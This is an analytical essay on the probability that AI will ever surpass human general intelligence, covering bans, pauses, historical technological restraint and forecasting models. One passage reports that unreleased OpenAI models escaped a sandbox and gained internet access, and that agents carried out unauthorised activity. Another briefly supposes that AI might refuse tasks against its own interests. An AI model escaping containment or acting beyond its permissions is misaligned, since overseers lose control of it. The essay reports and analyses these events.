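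Chalmers can't rule out that a global war or a technological accident will end progress before human-level AI arrives. He is less worried about resources. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people. A shortage would have to be permanent to prevent such machines altogether.

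The same is true of disasters. A war that destroyed every chip factory might set AI back by a century, but the survivors would know that earlier engineers had got a long way, and roughly how. Only extinction or a permanent collapse would stop AI for good. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may well wipe us out first. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and settled for a conclusion that holds if no defeater occurs. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely a defeater is.

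If AI wiped out humanity after surpassing people at most tasks, the forecast would already have come true. But a weaker system could make the forecast false, for example by helping someone engineer a disease that killed everyone.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though he gives little explicit argument for this. He may think so because he expects there to be enough energy and money, but can easily imagine most people no longer wanting such machines as the prospect of building them gets closer. He adds that machines more intelligent than people might decline to build their successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that successors would be against their interests. That would matter for an intelligence explosion, but it would happen only after machines had surpassed us.

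David Chalmers doubts that a prohibition could hold indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI of human level or above, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Dario Amodei now makes a similar argument, that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

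### A pause is different from a permanent stop

If every country halted AI development for ten years and then resumed, the date when AI surpasses people would be delayed by about a decade. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that something ends AI research for good, the pause would add about a 1% chance of that happening before people finished the work. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will ever surpass people should lower that to about 79%. They might raise it if they thought the extra decade of safety research would prevent a catastrophe.

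A ban changes the answer only if it never ends. The hazard rate of a ban is the probability that it ends in a given year, assuming it has lasted until then. If the rate in year $t$ is $h_t$, the chance that the ban lasts for ever is

$$P(\text{for ever}) = \prod_{t=0}^{\infty} (1 - h_t).$$

If a ban has the same chance of ending each year, however small, the probability that it lasts forever is zero. That probability is above zero only if the yearly chance of ending falls fast enough for the sum of the chances over all years to be finite. The table compares a ban that always has a 2% chance of ending within the year with one whose chance starts at 2% and halves every 25 years.

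| The ban lasts at least | Rate stays at 2% | Rate halves every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 36% | 58% |
| 100 years | 13% | 50% |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 48% |

A lasting ban therefore has to become steadily harder to break, which could happen. After two generations without AI research, few people would know how to do it, and most might see it much as they see chemical weapons. Governments could also use the AI they already had to watch for violations.

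Cheaper computation and better methods would make a ban harder to maintain. Epoch estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continued, something that takes $10^{25}$ operations now would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ after ten years, over 30,000 times less. A ban would slow this progress by stopping most of the research, but some would probably continue. As AI became cheaper to build, more groups would be able to build it, and the ban would hold only if all of them complied. If each group independently has a 95% chance of complying for a decade, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% for two groups and 60% for ten.

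### Pauses and bans in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI paused again in September when another model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access.

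Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors apparently didn't see the delay as ruinous, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

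Amodei has also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

These sacrifices count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, but they lasted days or weeks, and the companies intended to continue. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

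In a post of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. They asked other companies to make the same commitment. But their proposed limits restrict how far AI may surpass people, and would rise as safeguards improve, so AI could stay within them and still outperform people at most tasks.

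The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. If both conditions were met, the ban would amount to a long pause.

Two bills now before the US Congress would pause work on advanced AI systems and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced them in September. The pause would last until a new federal department had set safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, about half of what GPT-4 used, and lets the department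 adjust that figure every year. Some violations of the superintelligence ban would be punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bills define superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The first part of that definition is very close to what the forecasters predict, so a ban that worked everywhere would make the forecast false.

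A regulator would struggle to enforce a limit on AI capabilities. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that somebody would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. A company could also build separate specialist systems that together might count as superhuman AI, even though none of them surpasses people across most fields.

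The politics are also difficult. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and Sanders plans to bring his bill back in January. But the Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments and has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the government to support a similar ban, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

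A ban in one country would mostly cause a delay. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped for good and China continued at the same pace, AI that surpasses human general intelligence might arrive about a year later, or rather later than that if Chinese companies depend on copying American methods. The two governments agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, according to Reuters and Axios, but neither has agreed to stop development.

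Public opinion could change this faster than diplomacy. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot. There have been several. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Landes cites a count of about 45 local votes on data centres during the November elections, and voters passed some 33 restrictions. They were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are a poor measure of support for a ban on superintelligence.

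### Technologies that people have held back

The figures in the table come from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' study of cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back.

| Technology | Value forgone | Held back since | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
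| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) | Accidents, political decisions and local opposition that became national |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but earn little credit for benefits |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

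These sums are large enough to show that people don't always build whatever is valuable. AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially when regulation backs them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose far more than the fine. Restraint can also reinforce itself. American safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, so companies built fewer plants, learned less about building them cheaply, and found it harder to compete with other sources of power. Holding back a technology in this way could make it steadily less tempting, so the hazard rate of a ban might fall over time.

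But these cases are poor evidence that people can hold something back permanently and everywhere. France kept building reactors while Italy banned them. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and one for covid-19 after regulators had approved several vaccines. Geoengineering is the only one that nobody has done on a large scale, and the taboo on studying it has weakened. After the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

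Human cloning is probably a better example of worldwide restraint, although AI Impacts doesn't list it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by a similar method about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it. But hardly anyone would profit from cloning people, and would-be parents have other options. Genetic engineering of humans, which AI Impacts lists as a plausible case it hasn't investigated, shows how fragile such a norm can be. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison, but only after the twins had been born.

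AI Impacts' greatest doubt about these cases is whether any single company could have captured the value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would be cleaner air for everyone, and a vaccine maker with a two-month head start might have sold few extra doses. If no single company stood to gain a trillion dollars, the cases don't show a company resisting an incentive that large. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to resist than these cases suggest.

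Enforcement would be harder too. A nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, but inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a new AI model from one that is updating a search engine. The taboo on geoengineering held back a small field at an early stage, whereas many thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Governments also sometimes break rules in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a vast programme to develop them. But the most advanced AI currently needs huge quantities of chips from a handful of factories, which makes a ban easier to enforce than if anyone could train such a model at home.

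### What the surveys leave out

The HLMI forecasts assume that science continues without negative disruption, so they exclude wars, collapses and probably bans, although a respondent who would welcome a ban might not count it as a negative disruption. This makes them too high as unconditional forecasts, by an amount that depends on whether the forecast has a deadline. A 30% chance of a ten-year pause would considerably lower the probability of HLMI by 2045 but barely change the probability that it is ever built.

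For "ever", only a permanent stop has to come off. Someone who gives HLMI 90% on the survey's assumption, and who sees a 10% chance of a worldwide ban that never ends and a separate 5% chance of extinction or permanent collapse before machines get there, should give about

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.10 - 0.05) \approx 0.77.$$

LEAP's question about AGI did not assume undisrupted science, so its 80% should already allow for these risks, and subtracting them would count them twice.

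## How the arguments add up to more or less than one half

The chance that machines will ever surpass people at most tasks is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{ever}) = P(A) \times P(L \mid A) \times P(N \mid A, L).$$

$A$ means that human effort can produce AI that surpasses human general intelligence on most tasks, $L$ that people pursue it for long enough to succeed, and $N$ that nothing permanently prevents them. $A$ depends on both what physics allows and what people can find a way to build, so doubt about either lowers $P(A)$. $L$ is false if people lose interest or run out of money before they succeed. $N$ is false if a worldwide ban never ends or if humanity dies out first.

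| Achievable | Pursued long enough | Not prevented | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 48% |
| 60% | 95% | 85% | 48% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% |

If the three probabilities are equal, each has to exceed 79% for their product to pass one half. One serious doubt, combined with ordinary reservations about the other two, is enough to keep the product below one half. Someone who gives only 60% to "achievable", perhaps because they suspect that good judgement can't be trained, ends at 48%. Someone who is fairly confident in the technology but sees a 40% chance of permanent prevention ends within about a point of the same figure.

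### Seventy years without success

People have been trying to build such machines since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and the failure so far should lower anyone's credence that it is achievable. A simple hazard model shows by how much. Let $a$ be the credence someone held in 1956 and $h$ the chance of success in each year if the goal is achievable. After $n$ years without success, the credence should be

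$$P(A \mid \text{no success}) = \frac{a\,(1-h)^n}{a\,(1-h)^n + (1-a)}.$$

Take a starting credence of 90% and a yearly chance of 2%. If the goal is achievable, the chance of 70 failures in a row is $0.98^{70}$, or about 24%. If it isn't, failure is certain. The credence therefore falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.243}{0.9 \times 0.243 + 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

If surpassing people is achievable and people never stop trying, a constant yearly chance of success means they eventually succeed, so the model sets $P(L \mid A)$ to 1. With a 10% chance of permanent prevention, the probability that machines ever surpass people is then 0.69 × 1 × 0.9, or about 62%. Over the next 75 years, a 2% yearly chance gives $P(L \mid A) = 1 - 0.98^{75} \approx 0.78$, which lowers the result to 48%. On these assumptions, machines will probably surpass people eventually, but the chance that they do so by 2101 is slightly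 below one half.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Achievable, after the failures | Ever | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 62% | 48% |
| Starting credence of 99% | 96% | 86% | 67% |
| Starting credence of 70% | 36% | 33% | 25% |
| Yearly chance of 0.5% | 86% | 78% | 24% |
| Yearly chance of 5% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 30% chance of permanent prevention | 69% | 48% | 37% |
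| Failures count only from 2000 | 84% | 76% | 59% |
| Yearly chance grew 8% a year until it reached 2% in 2026 | 87% | 79% | 61% |

Raising the assumed yearly chance of solving the problem from 2% to 5% cuts the overall chance of success from 62% to 18%. This is correct, though it seems backwards. If the problem were that easy, it would almost certainly have been solved by now, so 70 years of failure would be strong evidence that it can't be solved. The failures are much weaker evidence for someone who always expected the problem to be hard.

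The starting credence matters even more. With a 2% yearly chance and a 10% chance of prevention, anyone who began below about 84% should now be below one half. Any reason to start at 90% rather than 80% has to come from outside the model, from the argument that brains show such machines to be possible.

The weakest assumption is the constant yearly chance. A handful of researchers with 1950s computers can't have been as likely to succeed in a year as today's industry. If effort grew by 8% a year, half of all the work since 1956 took place in the last nine years, so the early failures should carry very little weight. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* also tests a later starting date, 2000, because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Either change puts even the 75-year forecast above one half.

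The opposite error is to assume that $P(L \mid A)$ must be close to 1. Effort can't grow by 8% a year forever, and if each advance needs more work than the last, the yearly chance of success will fall once growth stops. If it falls fast enough, $P(L \mid A)$ would be well below 1, because people could pursue an achievable goal indefinitely and never reach it.

The model also uses only one fact about AI, that nobody has succeeded yet. If recent progress is three times as likely when the goal is achievable as when some permanent obstacle lies ahead, the 69% rises to 87%, and "ever" to 78%. If progress is only 1.2 times as likely, because such an obstacle would not be visible yet, "ever" rises only to 65%.

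### Five models and their average

Researchers built more elaborate models in the years before chatbots became common. Epoch AI reviewed five of them in 2023 and asked its staff how much weight each deserved. The percentages are chances of transformative AI or AGI by 2100, except in the emulation model, which forecasts a working simulation of a whole human brain.

| Model | What it estimates | By 2100 | Weight | What it leaves out |
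|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | When people can afford as much computation as nature needed | 78% | 0.50 | Obstacles other than computation, and other routes |
| Semi-informative priors | How long comparable goals have taken | 20% | 0.28 | How capable AI already is |
| Phase transitions | How much the economy grows between revolutions in production | 21% | 0.16 | Any direct evidence about AI |
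| Insights | How fast researchers make major discoveries | 15% | 0.03 | Any speeding up of discovery |
| Brain emulation | When hardware, money, scanning and neuroscience will all be ready | 88% | 0.03 | Links between the four, and other routes |

Epoch's weighted average is 54%, or 51% using the rounded figures in the table. It is above one half only because of the biological anchors model, since the other four models average about 24% with the same relative weights. Epoch's staff disagreed about the weights. One person's weights imply about 46% by 2100, and another's imply about 69%. An average like this mainly reflects how much a few people trusted one model, so it is weak evidence about the world.

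Two of the low forecasts come from models that count rare events. The phase-transition model builds on Robin Hanson's work on the few times the world economy moved to a much faster mode of growth. It estimates how many times the economy will double before the next such shift, and its AI forecast also depends on a separate guess about whether AI will cause that shift. The insights model counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and assumes they will continue at their average pace since 1945. Its median date is after the year 3000. Both models place a large share of their probability in the centuries after 2100, so neither implies that AI will never surpass human general intelligence.

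### What Davidson's 20% means

Davidson's forecast is the best worked out of the low ones. He begins with Laplace's rule, which for a run of $N$ failures gives a chance of $1/(N+2)$ that the next attempt succeeds. Applied to AI from 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal. He therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number $m$:

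$$P(\text{success next year}) = \frac{1}{N+m}.$$

The chance in the first year is then $1/m$, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of $m$. To choose it, Davidson looks at several reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases. Well-funded sciences often reach remarkable goals within decades. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He therefore wants to give AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which means an $m$ of no more than about 1,000. But technologies that transform work and society are very rare. He counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions, and concludes that $m$ should be at least 100. He settles on about 300.

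With one trial a year, this gives 18% by 2100. Davidson counts fast growth in researchers and computing as extra trials, and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His final figure is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He counts a system as AGI if it can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, even if it has no physical skills.

The scepticism in this forecast is about when AGI will arrive. With $m = 300$, one trial a year and Davidson's 10% chance that AGI is impossible, the chance that people eventually build it is still about 88% after 70 years of failure, if they keep trying for ever. The chance that they will have succeeded passes one half only after nearly 500 more years. Someone who accepts Davidson's method but doubts that machines will ever surpass people must therefore think that AGI is much more likely to be impossible than he assumes,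 or that people won't keep trying for centuries.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the model "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial whose odds could determine those of all later trials. Davidson accepts that AI research isn't a series of independent trials. He also built a version in which several steps had to succeed in order, and after a few decades its chance of success on the next trial was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help with choosing $m$, which he calls highly subjective. His reviewers proposed reference classes as different as hard business problems and wild ancient ambitions such as immortality.

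### What happened to biological anchors

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks its most controversial assumption, that progress would follow the growth of computation fairly smoothly, has held up well, but its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible to him. The main error was in Cotra's estimate of how much the efficiency of algorithms improves each year, which she had said was the number she researched least. She expected about 30%, largely on the evidence of one study of image recognition, and later data from Epoch suggested 200%.

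Effective computation therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year, instead of the model's projected 3.6-fold. Davidson had published an extension of Cotra's model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into that version, the median moved to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that Cotra's original model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such inputs. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

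None of this tests the assumption that matters most to whether AI will ever surpass human general intelligence, that enough computation will produce such an AI. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to simulate the whole of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. That seems fair for a forecast of dates, but Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger for the long run, because assuming that growth continues without limit is enough to determine the answer.

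The model's output also depends on who supplies the inputs. When the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament replaced some of Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' estimates, the chance of transformative AI fell from 78% to about 61% by 2100, and was about 35% by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, though the question used a demanding definition, growth in world output of more than 15% in a single year. They gave 13% to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour by then. These answers date from the months around ChatGPT's release. They are hard to reconcile with the 75% that superforecasters gave for AGI by 2100, and suggest that people who seem confident about AGI in general can be very doubtful about a concrete version of it.

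### Ten steps to under one per cent

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far lower number in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all human work at human cost or less, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They gave 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16% to running costs of under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, and 46% to a massive expansion of chip and power production. Those four multiply to 1.8%. The other six, which include building cheap, capable robots and avoiding wars, pandemics and other disruptions, lower the total to 0.4%.

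The argument has force because people who imagine a future technology tend to consider one obstacle at a time and forget that all of them have to be overcome. If ten steps must all succeed, their probabilities have to average about 93% for the overall odds to be even, and few people would claim to be that sure about ten uncertain things.

Some readers replied that the steps are correlated. If AI runs cheaply, for example, companies have a much stronger reason to build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but answered that the 46% is already conditional on success at the earlier steps and would otherwise be far lower. This fully answers the mathematical objection, because conditional probabilities multiply to the right result however correlated the steps are. It is much harder to be sure that the estimates really are conditional, because by the fifth step a forecaster has to imagine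 a world in which several things she thinks improbable have already happened, and she may keep picturing something closer to the present.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a stronger objection, that the argument was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required several things to go right when success in one area could make up for failure in another. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring every one of them to be above its own. If each is as likely to be above as below, that gives

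$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%,$$

when the true answer is 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that conditional estimates avoid this mistake. Christiano answered that they don't, because a step that isn't necessary shouldn't be in the product at all. He is right about chips, algorithms and robots, which plainly trade off. He is on weaker ground about wars and pandemics, since the paper counts only those severe enough to delay AGI past 2043.

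The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other step, and it relies on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Christiano thought that estimate was far too high, because machines already matched people at many visual tasks with millions of times less computation than it implied. The two sides ended up agreeing that they differed mainly on how quickly AI would speed up its own development.

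A more general problem is that listing steps lowers almost any estimate. Cautious people seldom give any step more than 95%, and fourteen steps at 95% multiply to 49%. An engineer in 1961 who listed twelve things that had to go right for a moon landing by 1970, and gave each 80%, would have put the chance at 7%. The formula with $A$, $L$ and $N$ has the same weakness. Someone who gives "achievable" 85% as a whole might split it into five parts, give each 90%, and get 59%. These answers contradict each other, and she has to decide which one she believes, which splitting the question further won't settle.

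Even if every number is right, the estimate is little evidence about whether AI will ever surpass human general intelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress how short twenty years is, and expect AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the coming decades. A war that delayed AGI from 2040 to 2060 would make their forecast correct without making AGI any less likely in the long run. With no deadline and a 95% probability for each of the ten steps, the product is 60%.

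### Several routes and a shared obstacle

Optimists can turn the argument around by listing routes where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list steps. If success on any one route is enough, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

Suppose that current methods have a 40% chance of success, some new way of learning 40%, brain emulation 30%, and a route that nobody has thought of 20%. Each will probably fail, but if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%.

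Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that Cotra's dates were too late. If deep learning (training large neural networks) would take until the 2050s, he expected people to discover something better before then, so AI should arrive earlier either way. Alexander considers this reasoning basically right, though progress so far has come from deep learning and no replacement has appeared. Cotra similarly thought her model would understate the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because people might well have found an entirely different path by, say, 2075.

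The corresponding problem is that one obstacle may block every route. The next table keeps the four routes' chances of success at 40%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and varies only how much of the risk of failure comes from an obstacle that would block all four.

| Chance of a shared obstacle | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 49.5% |

So two people can agree on how likely each method is to succeed, yet one can put the overall probability above one half and the other below it. They disagree about why the methods would fail. If large language models fail because predicting text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, a system trained on video may do better. But if they fail because nobody can tell good long-range judgement from bad until years later, that system will probably fail too.

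Brain emulation is valuable here because it avoids that obstacle. A copy of someone with good judgement should also have good judgement, without anyone having to score it during training. But emulation isn't fully independent of the other routes. They all need cheap computing and patient investors, and a permanent ban could cover them all. If AI companies collapsed after a decade of disappointment, money for scanning brains might disappear as well. Epoch AI also points out a link in the other direction, since successful AI would leave people less reason to emulate a brain.

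Listing routes also tends to raise an estimate, just as listing steps lowers it. In the 1990s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give an event a higher total probability when they judge its specific forms one by one than when they judge it as a whole. A forecaster can raise the total by inventing a fifth and a sixth route and giving each 10%. A useful check is to estimate the chance that all the routes fail for the same reason, and to try to name that reason.

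### Evidence that repeats itself

The evidence has a similar problem to the steps and routes, because ten arguments that rely on the same facts are worth little more than one. One argument, such as the forecasters' answers, might raise a doubter's credence from 40% to 57%. A second of equal strength would then raise it to 73% if it were independent, but would leave it at 57% if it only restated the first.

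METR's time horizons, Epoch's index and the scores on FrontierMath measure different things, but they mostly describe the same few models from the same few companies. Together they confirm that the progress isn't an accident of one test, but they amount to roughly one piece of evidence about whether it will continue. Growth in computation and improvements in algorithms explain that progress, so they aren't separate evidence of it. They do give a reason to think that the trend depends on inputs people can keep supplying, at least for a time.

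Forecasters have seen all of this, so a survey median already reflects most of the evidence from trends. Someone who has raised her credence because of METR's results shouldn't raise it by the full amount again because superforecasters agree. Epoch's review separated the two kinds of evidence. The five judgement-based forecasts gave an average probability of 88% by 2100, compared with 54% for the five models. The gap could reflect knowledge that the models leave out, or optimism that the forecasters share.

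The models overlap with one another and with the judgements. Davidson took his computing forecasts and one of his anchors from Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's later personal forecast, one of the five judgements, uses her own model. Another of the five comes from Holden Karnofsky, who put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He disclosed there that three of the analyses he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. This overlap doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong, but if Cotra's approach is mistaken, several of the ten are too.

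Arguments add most when they bear on different factors in the product. Human brains are evidence that the goal is physically possible, and would be even if AI research had got nowhere. Recent progress is evidence that people can find methods that work. The value of human labour is a reason to expect them to keep trying, and the record of bans and taboos bears on whether they could be permanently prevented. Evolution is also evidence of physical possibility. It provides some further evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce, though the possibility that Earth was unusually lucky weakens this. Investment is harder to place, because companies spend more when benchmark scores rise, so their spending adds little independent evidence about whether the technology will work.

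Automated research raises the product mainly by making $L$ more likely, and could lower it by making $N$ less likely.

### When an objection fails

Much of the case for superhuman AI consists of replies to arguments that it can't happen, and many of the replies are good. The theorem about learning from human behaviour doesn't apply to the real problem, and Searle's rulebook argument doesn't show a limit on what a machine can do. But refuting an argument for a limit on AI's abilities isn't evidence that no limit exists. Someone who had relied on the argument should go back to whatever credence the rest of the evidence supports.

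Suppose a doubter gives a 50% chance that the goal is unachievable. She assigns 10 points of this to a mathematical barrier, 10 to a permanent shortage of suitable data, and 30 to obstacles that she can't name. If somebody convinces her that the mathematical barrier doesn't exist, she should remove it and rescale what is left:

$$\frac{10 + 30}{100 - 10} \approx 44\%.$$

If she also stops worrying about data, her probability of "unachievable" falls to 30/80, or 37.5%. With a 10% chance of permanent prevention and no risk that people give up, her credence in "ever" rises from 45% to 56%, so the replies take her past one half. But more than a third of her probability is still on "unachievable", and no reply to a published objection can reduce it, because nobody has stated the obstacle. Only further progress can, especially on long and poorly defined work, where an unknown obstacle would be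 most likely to appear.

Critics of forecasts make the same mistake in reverse. Alexander complains that many people, after showing that Cotra's model might be wrong, acted as if AI must be far away. The model was wrong, but when Crox corrected the inputs to Davidson's version of it, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.
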